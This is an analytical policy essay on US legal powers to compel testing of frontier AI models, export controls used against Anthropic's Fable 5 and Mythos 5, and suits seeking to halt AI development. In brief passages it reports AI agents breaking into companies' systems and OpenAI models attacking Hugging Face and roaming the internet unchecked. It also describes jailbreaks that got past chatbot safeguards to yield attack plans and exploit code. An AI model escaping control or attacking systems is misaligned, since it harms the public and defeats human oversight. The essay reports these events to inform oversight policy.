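Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have each lasted a few months. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two gaps in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. Congress then extended the Act to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and the annual defence bill moved the expiry date to 30 September (Congressional Research Service, February 2026 update). A stopgap funding law signed on 2 September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*) has since moved it to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

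So the Defense Production Act was in force in early December. The president had invoked it in the autumn to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* noted that lawmakers had few working days left before the deadline.

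A lapse might not end the information power immediately. The Congressional Research Service does not list section 705 among the Act's few permanent sections, but its text gives the president the power while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. A developer would argue that the expiry clause overrides that text, and a court would have to decide. Section 708, which is permanent, lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with protection from antitrust suits. Developers could use it to agree on common safety tests, but officials cannot compel them to.

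A pending bill would change the balance between these powers. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), also by the Congressional Research Service, explains that the bill would extend the Act to September 2031 and allow priority orders under Title I only in a declared emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also add public health events to the definition of national defence, which would strengthen the argument that information about engineered viruses serves the Act. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

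### Emergency powers and the major questions doctrine

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings that involve foreign countries or their nationals, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Institute for Law & AI sketches how he could use this power to create a partial testing regime, requiring American developers to complete a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. Every large American developer has customers abroad, so few would want to skip the evaluation. But IEEPA exempts "information" and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a model's weights fall within that exemption. It would also be hard to present a domestic threat, such as a student in Ohio using an American model to make a virus, as a foreign emergency. Biden's order used IEEPA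 only to have Commerce require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful models on rented American chips.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is an even worse fit. In a war or national emergency, it lets the president close or take over radio stations and certain devices that give off electromagnetic radiation. This might cover the computers in a data centre, but only if they could serve as a navigation aid more than five miles away. According to the institute, no president has used the section. It would let him shut down a data centre, which is very different from ordering a test. Ball and Frazier think courts would reject either statute as a basis for reviewing American companies' models.

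The major questions doctrine also makes courts sceptical of new uses for old statutes. Under it, they expect clear words from Congress before the executive settles a matter of vast economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to rule that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an old section of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's power generation away from coal.

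The major questions doctrine probably would not block a reporting order. A few companies would answer questions about work they had already done, which costs little and has decades of precedent. An order barring the sale of frontier models until officials have tested them would control when one of the country's most valuable industries could release its products, and nothing in section 705 of the Defense Production Act or in IEEPA plainly authorises that. An order to run one test without delaying the launch falls between the two. The government could call it a modest request for information, while the developer would argue that the first such order makes the president the regulator of AI.

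The tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, made it riskier to rely on a stretched reading of IEEPA. In February 2026 six justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A developer resisting a compulsory test could therefore win the votes of justices who dislike the doctrine by arguing that "regulate" does not mean "test". The ruling is less of a problem for the overseas subscriptions sketch, because IEEPA expressly allows the president to prohibit foreign transactions, and allowing them on conditions is a smaller step. It also does not bear directly on section 705, whose text authorises demands for information. Some lawyers would add that courts should relax the major questions doctrine where national security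 is at stake, and Justice Kavanaugh's dissent made that argument for foreign affairs.

### Testing as a condition of a contract

The government can impose conditions on companies that want its contracts, even without the power to regulate them directly. Under the Procurement Act, the president can set terms for federal contracts if they have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing. The Institute for Law & AI thought an order adding safety conditions to AI contracts would probably pass this lenient test. The most aggressive version would require every AI contract to bar the supplier from releasing any sufficiently advanced model until a reviewer had judged it safe. It could also require contractors to refuse to deal with developers that had not accepted the same terms.

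The institute's confidence looks too high for that version. Three federal appeals courts blocked enforcement of President Biden's order that contractors' staff be vaccinated against Covid-19, partly because its link to purchasing was so loose. A test of the model that an agency is buying has a much closer link, since any buyer wants to know whether a product is safe. A ban on releasing the supplier's other models to the public is more like the vaccine order. Agencies would therefore face little legal risk in demanding tests of the models they buy. That would often be enough, because the developer usually sells much the same model to everyone. But a supplier could leave a dangerous new model out of its federal offer and sell it elsewhere first.

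### Testing by agreement

The United States has so far tested frontier models with their developers' consent. In August 2024 the body that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its first published test of this kind, done jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two teams tested the model's skill in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. The American team found that publicly known tricks usually got past the safeguards it tested. The institutes published that result about a month after Anthropic released the model in October 2024. Under such agreements, the testers report weaknesses and the developer decides what to do about them.

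The order of 2 June 2026 made this practice more formal. It asks developers for up to 30 days of access before a model goes to other trusted partners, such as companies that operate power grids or banks. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and general release comes later. The draft that Trump dropped in May would have asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter. He reportedly dropped it because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese rivals. The National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models count, using a classified benchmark. A developer can ask officials whether its model qualifies, but it cannot check for itself because the threshold is not published.

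The order's clause disclaiming mandatory licensing or preclearance is a guide to how officials and courts should interpret the order. It does not remove any power Congress gave the president under another statute, and he could sign a different order at any time. But a developer could cite the clause in a lawsuit as evidence that the administration itself saw no basis for compulsion. Arnold & Porter points out that the order does not specify what happens to a company that does not join, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for joining.

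The framework that followed in August remains unpublished. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes it as a voluntary way to test advanced models' hacking abilities, completed weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that when the September accord was unveiled, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

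In the accord, the companies agreed to try to stop their tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways and to use "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The audit standard suits the danger of losing control of a model, because a model that escapes its test environment is not doing what its designers intended. It suits misuse less well, because a model that gives a student accurate answers about virology may be working as designed, and an auditor applying only that standard could pass it.

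Agencies can also test models that are already on sale, without needing anyone's permission. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested four popular chatbots in the spring of 2026 while posing as an ordinary customer. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that each chatbot resisted at some point, but investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained attack plans that outside experts judged workable. The agency ran only one test on each chatbot, so the result is weak evidence of how the products compare. CAISI similarly tested DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, in 2025. Both methods work only on publicly available models, so they come too late to prevent a dangerous release.

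| Arrangement | What testers look for | Who tests | When | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, since 2024 | Help with biology and hacking, skill in software development, weak safeguards | CAISI, sometimes with the UK institute | Before and after release, as agreed | CAISI tells the developer, which decides |
| June 2026 order and August framework | Hacking ability | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Order sets no consequence |
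| September 2026 accord | Systems that do not work as intended, including unintended hacking | Auditors hired by the companies | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | No legal penalty |
| Government Accountability Office study | Help with attacks | The office's own staff | After release | Report to Congress |

None of these arrangements gives the testers authority to delay a launch. Officials can press a developer in other ways, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June, but those rely on the export rules or informal requests. Ball and Frazier propose a way to use bad test results without restricting the developer. CAISI would test a model for two or three weeks and pass any serious cyber findings to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. If the agency's director judged a significant incident likely to occur imminently, he could draw on an existing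 federal recovery fund to help hospitals, utilities and local governments find and fix their security weaknesses. This could reduce the harm from a cyberattack even if the developer changed nothing. If the tests found a danger involving pathogens, the government could fix much less in the same few weeks.

Testers also need staff and money, and CAISI is short of both. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If it tested 20 models a year and did nothing else, it could spend $500,000 on each. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. The White House has since asked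 the centre's officials to report to it informally, which critics fear will let politicians alter or suppress findings. Others think the president's attention might bring the centre more money. An official test is less useful to a developer's rivals, customers and insurers if nobody outside the government can learn the result.

A legal power to order tests would not solve this shortage by itself, but the developer would no longer control which model the testers see, how long they have it and whether its refusals are switched off. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which suggests ways to strengthen a 2026 executive order, argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions.

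### Who could order a test today

As of early December 2026, no American official has a clear legal power to make a developer test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The secretary of commerce comes closest. With a new executive order, he could again demand the results of tests that developers have already run, and he would probably win if a company sued. He would probably lose a suit over an order to run new tests. There is a reasonable argument that a survey can require a company to produce new information, but a court would have to accept that a section officials have used to count factories also authorises a national testing programme. Judge Lin took 17 days to block the first measures against Anthropic, so a developer that challenged an order promptly might have a ruling before its planned launch.

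A contracting officer can require tests of a model her agency is buying, but the developer can decline the sale. The president could extend that requirement across the government without Congress, though he has not done so.

The FTC might get furthest toward requiring testing before release, through a settlement. The Institute for Law & AI notes that most of the agency's data-security cases ended with companies agreeing to specified security practices and checks by outside auditors. FTC orders usually last 20 years. If the FTC found in its current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that either had broken consumer law, the company might accept independent testing before each major release to end the case. That duty would be enforceable through civil penalties, and it could cover biology as well as hacking if the agency asked for both. It would bind only a company that had signed, and the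 FTC would first need a strong enough case to persuade the company to sign. The FTC's reversal in the Rytr case also shows that a later commission can cancel such an order.

The clearest compulsory testing power in either jurisdiction is the European Commission's right to evaluate models itself, but that comes from the AI Act, a statute written for AI. The Commission can use it if the developer's documents leave doubt about compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The power applies once a model is on the European market, when customers may already be using it.

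## Whether an export order can keep a model off the market

A test protects people only if somebody can act on a bad result. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to act on one, although another company had run the test and Anthropic disputed what the result meant. Within hours of the order, Anthropic had withdrawn two models from all customers worldwide. The order is the strongest American example of the third demand, withholding a model. Whether the department could do the same to a developer that fought the order depends on whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export.

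### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend software. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the answer when a request looks like part of a cyberattack.

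Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement would last until the department sent another letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic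 had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

Lutnick had not restricted American customers, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. The company therefore switched both models off for everybody. Its own foreign employees lost access too. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that a ban on foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

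Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covers more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed under the order.

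He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable went back on sale the next day. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, his withdrawal letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

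Anthropic's own list was more specific. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised officials early access to the model and its safeguards so that they could test them before a broad release. It also offered staff, computing power and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. The company was already doing some of this. Still, an order about foreign access helped produce a promise of pre-deployment testing, which no official clearly had the power to require. Neither Anthropic's account nor the reports of Lutnick's letter mention a penalty for breaking that promise.

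### Two accounts of the danger

The administration's account came partly from the former adviser David Sacks. As Rozenshtein relays it, a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". By this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and they issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

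Anthropic denied that the danger was new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence. The technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and it had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It added that American officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

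Anthropic later compared Fable with other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that tried to write the exploit code succeeded, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is the right comparison because a jailbreak adds danger only if it gives an attacker something not easily available elsewhere. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but the government has published no evidence against its conclusion. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials could answer that a technique that finds minor flaws in one program might find serious ones in another, and that they could not tell in a few days how far it would generalise. That would justify a short pause, but 18 days may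 have been longer than they needed to find out.

The jailbreak also doesn't explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos, since its approved partners already had a version with fewer safeguards. According to Semafor, officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Export officials have long dealt with the risk that a legitimate customer may pass technology on to an adversary.

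The pause had some lasting effect. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. Companies that had been using Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their software lost access for two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order may have left networks slightly less safe while it lasted.

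### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Act covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations.

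BIS usually restricts a technology by publishing a rule, but an is-informed letter is quicker because it takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to stop semiconductors and chipmaking equipment from going to particular Chinese customers suspected of links to weapons programmes. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, since it named no suspect customer and covered every foreign national.

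Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The military-intelligence rule, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The interim-controls clause of the 2018 Act lets the department temporarily control emerging technologies essential to national security.

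The military-intelligence rule covers only part of the order. Foreign intelligence services would want a model that finds unknown flaws in software, and Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supports that concern. But a Canadian lawyer who uses Fable to draft contracts doesn't work for Chinese military intelligence, and the firm knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement under this rule. If officials justified the requirement by the risk that a Chinese agent might sign up from anywhere with a false passport, the same reasoning would apply to Americans, since the agent could also claim to be American. Export law gives Commerce no power to ban Americans from using an American product at home.

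The interim-controls clause isn't limited to particular countries, so it suits a worldwide order better. But it has its own procedure, and four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the Act's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public before treating the models as an emerging technology.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Neither provision applies unless an export, reexport or transfer takes place. If Anthropic copied a model's weights to a server in Seoul, it would be sending the model abroad. Fable's customers send text to a server and get text back, but they never receive the weights.

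To restrict foreign nationals inside the United States, the government needs the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A company releases technology when it lets someone inspect an item in a way that reveals how the technology works, or when it shares that information in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. Someone typing questions into Fable sees neither its weights nor its design. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights probably does receive controlled technology, so the rule supports the ban much better for some foreign employees than for customers.

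BIS also took the position, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 on ordinary software, that a company does not export a program by letting foreigners use it remotely, as long as it does not transfer the software or its underlying technology. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June and that businesses rely on them. The House seemed to share this understanding in January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote use of controlled items, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. Legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt, so the bill does not prove that BIS lacked the power. But its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, thought the text was still needed after the Anthropic order, and on 17 June, five days after the order, he proposed it as an amendment to a larger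 bill (Lawler, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

BIS has since become more willing to regulate remote services. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires some overseas data centres to get permission before providing large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China and other restricted places, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule weakens the argument that BIS always leaves remote services alone, but it concerns advanced chips in data centres outside the United States, so it does not settle whether an American server exports anything when it answers a question from Canada.

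Another problem for the government is that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. Object code is the version of a program that machines run, and a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that programmers wrote. Harvard Law Review argues that if this possibility does not make object code a release of technology, then a model's answers should not count as one just because someone could learn something about the model from them. The comparison helps Anthropic most with foreign customers inside the United States. Sending object code overseas can still be an export, so for customers abroad the company would have to rely on the fact that no software leaves its servers.

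The regulations also exempt published technology and software. Harvard Law Review calls this exemption a plausible defence for Anthropic, since anyone could use Fable. The defence would be weak if the controlled item is the model itself, because Anthropic keeps the weights secret. It looks more relevant if the controlled item is the model's answers, which the company was selling to the general public. Commerce therefore has a problem whichever item it chooses, because customers do not receive the weights and the answers may be exempt.

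Because of this exemption, the export rules generally do not cover a model once its developer has published the weights. Anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can reverse the release. Commerce would therefore have to act before publication.

### Distillation and dangerous answers

The government's best-known reply concerns distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of a more capable one. A developer that asks Fable millions of questions might reproduce some of its skill without seeing the weights. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that in September Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. One of the newspaper's sources said better defences against distillation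 had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model. If that is true, valuable technical ability does leave the company through its models' answers. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

Concern about distillation would justify a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. Distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so Commerce could have targeted bulk use or the developers suspected of distilling. A foreign student who asks Fable for help with an essay transfers almost none of the model's abilities. Reports of the letter don't indicate that Lutnick relied on distillation, and Anthropic's figure came out three months after the letter.

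Rozenshtein offers a better theory for the government. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled. The government would not need to stretch the meaning of "release," because the customer plainly receives the answer. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick controlled whole models without naming the items their answers might help to build. His order also covered answers the models had not yet given.

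This theory could extend to the virus example, because export rules already control technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens. If a model gave a foreign student detailed laboratory instructions, they might count as a controlled export. The exemption for published material would cover anything the student could find in scientific papers. A developer could comply by blocking the remaining answers for foreign users, so the theory would support an order to install a filter more easily than an order to withdraw the whole model.

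The table gives the likely answer for each kind of access, assuming that Commerce has validly made the model a controlled item.

| Access to the model | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| The company copies the weights to a server abroad | Yes |
| A foreign employee works directly with the weights in California | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A customer abroad sends prompts | Doubtful, since BIS has treated remote use of software as a service |
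| A foreign customer in the United States sends prompts | Very doubtful, since the customer sees neither technology nor source code |
| A foreign customer receives instructions for making a controlled item | Possibly, for that answer |
| An American customer in the United States sends prompts | No |

Most of Anthropic's lost business falls in the rows where the legal case is weak or absent. A court might have upheld a narrower order covering the weights and the foreign staff who handle them, but that order would have left Fable on sale.

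### Other ways to control a model

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, put the weights of the most advanced closed models on Commerce's list of controlled technology. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Commerce said the rule had "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the department had no active entry that covered Anthropic's weights, so it had to resort to a letter.

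The old rule would not have settled the matter either, since a control on weights barely covers customers who use a model without receiving its weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for dangerous models under its temporary category for newly controlled items. Every developer could then check its own model against the same thresholds. BIS would still need a convincing reason to treat a prompt as an export.

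A different part of the 2018 Act lets Commerce regulate what Americans do, anywhere in the world, to support foreign military intelligence services or biological and chemical weapons. Providing a service can count as support, so the department might not have to prove that anything was exported. But it would have to connect Anthropic's service to those activities, and ordinary foreign customers have no such connection. Lutnick did not rely on this power.

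Emergency economic powers cover services more easily than export law does, and the Treasury already uses them to stop companies from supplying some cloud services to Russia. But the exemption for informational materials would be a serious obstacle, as with the overseas subscriptions considered earlier. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter, according to Harvard Law Review.

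### Why no court decided

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the 2018 Act and the emergency-powers statute. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion had asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, so no judge ruled on whether a prompt is an export.

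A future plaintiff would face an extra obstacle because the 2018 Act exempts most of Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court. A developer would therefore have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it had acted unreasonably. The arguments about "release" fit this requirement because they concern the limits of the department's power. After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic might also have claimed retaliation, since Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order and tied it to his own decision to expel the company. But proving retaliation would require evidence about Lutnick's motives, and the record of the Pentagon case concerned other officials.

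Anthropic chose to negotiate, which may have been sensible even if it expected to win in court. The first ruling in its suit against the Pentagon took 17 days, and Commerce withdrew the export order after 18. A developer that is losing money under an order will often prefer a quick settlement to a judgment that may arrive after the order has ended. After a settlement, the government can issue another letter without having lost a case.

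Congress has not resolved the question either. On 18 June, the four House members, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same ability, who could restore access, and on what criteria.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that no other departments had formally reviewed the order and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Kessler said is-informed letters do not necessarily follow the same process. His explanation covers such letters in general, but leaves open whether the interim-controls clause, which Lutnick also cited, required further steps.

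After a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. He also told members that if companies did not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order, BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models. His remarks strongly support the de facto licensing argument, because the official who controls the export power presented it as a reason to cooperate with testing.

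### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the Anthropic order and expected to stagger the release, but the government asked for more than the company had expected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, the request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick also discussed the model with Altman two days before its launch.

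On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. The government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the long-term default. DW reports that officials worried, as they had with Anthropic, that foreign militaries or intelligence services might use the model to exploit software flaws.

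CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) called this a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

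Both descriptions can be accurate. OpenAI received no known export letter, so it could legally have launched in June, but Anthropic's shutdown gave it a reason not to. Officials went further with GPT-5.6 than with the Anthropic order in one respect, because they tested the model and influenced its release before the public had it. But the arrangement had less legal force, since OpenAI could have ended it without breaking any known rule.

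No later American model appears to have publicly received the same treatment by early December 2026. OpenAI held back a model in September over its own safety concerns. Companies may have agreed to other delays privately. The August framework may have replaced improvised requests with routine ones, but it remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have stopped delaying models or now do so less publicly.

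### What the order could do again

The Anthropic case shows that Commerce can stop a release quickly. No lawsuit has moved nearly as fast, and no European privacy regulator has taken a product away from so many people. But the order came three days after launch. That delay may matter little if the danger is a steady flow of cyberattacks, because each day the model is offline prevents some of them. It matters more in the virus example, because a student who obtains usable instructions on the first day still has them after the model goes offline.

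Officials can send an is-informed letter before a model launches. If CAISI found a danger during the 30 days of early access, Lutnick could tell the developer that it needed a licence before any foreigner used the model. He could also grant the licence on conditions, as he in effect did when he approved a list of Mythos customers. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies. Licence conditions could be more proportionate than a shutdown, but companies would still need to know what officials wanted.

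The main weakness of the precedent is that Americans lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners in time. Every frontier developer now has a strong incentive to build the ability to do so, perhaps by asking users for identity documents or selling its riskiest models only to verified companies. A developer with that ability could obey the same letter and keep offering the model to Americans. It would lose its foreign revenue, which might be enough to make it negotiate.

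Developers might still do what Commerce wants because they dislike fighting the department that licenses their exports. This pressure works best on companies with large foreign sales and many foreign employees. It would work less well on a developer that serves only American customers, or one that publishes its weights.

### Dangers inside the United States

An export order is poorly suited to a danger that involves no foreigners. An American student in Ohio who uses an American model to make a virus exports nothing. In June such a student would have lost access to Fable, but only as a side effect, and identity checks would let the student keep access.

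Loss of control is even harder to prevent with an export order, because the danger may come from American staff using a model internally on American servers. Lutnick's letter did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using Fable and Mythos or continuing to train them during the 18 days of the June order. Barring foreign employees would slow the work, since American developers recruit many of their researchers abroad. But it would also slow safety research, and the company could reassign its remaining staff to whatever it considered most urgent.

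Export law might help with one kind of loss of control, in which a model copies its own weights to a server outside the United States. Companies can face civil penalties for unlicensed exports that they did not intend, so an order covering the weights would give the developer another reason to guard them. No court has decided whether a developer "exports" a model that copies itself abroad. Many other failures would involve no transfer of weights, because a model can attack computers over the internet while its weights stay where they are.

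Officials could nearly always find a foreign-intelligence reason to restrict a frontier model, since any very capable model would interest foreign spies. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security, as the appeals court did in the Pentagon case. A determined administration could therefore use export law against a model it feared for domestic reasons. But the order would still ban only foreign access, so the developer could comply and run the model at home as much as it liked.

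Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Dario Amodei, the chief executive whose models Lutnick restricted, had called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders two days before the letter. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. This was broader than the known dispute in June, which concerned only cyberattacks. Ted Lieu, one of the four House members who questioned Lutnick's use of export law, argued in August for a new power to shut models down. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), published by his office, cites the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and spent four days on the internet unchecked. An export licence would not have dealt with that danger, because it began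 inside an American company's own tests.

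## Whether a court can halt development before a disaster

An injunction could cover the danger that an export licence doesn't, because a judge with authority over a developer can restrict what it does inside its own buildings, even if no foreigner or customer is involved, and can fine it for disobeying. In 2026, Florida, eight other states and a group of four nonprofits asked American courts for such orders. All their requests fall under the fourth demand, a limit on training or internal use. As far as is publicly known, no judge had ruled on any of them by early December.

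### The 2026 suits

| Plaintiffs | Defendants | Filed | Main legal grounds | Order sought on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | 1 June, with a motion on 28 September | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, public nuisance | No new models without independent outside guardrails and approval |
| Eight states | OpenAI | 14 October | Consumer protection, public nuisance | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values |
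| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies | 12 November | California's Unfair Competition Law, through public nuisance | No development or deployment of new models |

Florida's case against OpenAI began as a dispute over a chatbot. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of telling families that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and got children addicted. The office asks the court to stop these practices "in the State of Florida". According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, the complaint has ten counts and demands up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

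The attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for much more in September, three days after OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the six orders his motion requested. The first would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without outside guardrails and approval. The others would keep ChatGPT from minors in Florida, restrict the collection of young children's data, and stop OpenAI from overstating the chatbot's safety, presenting it as human, or designing it to prolong conversations.

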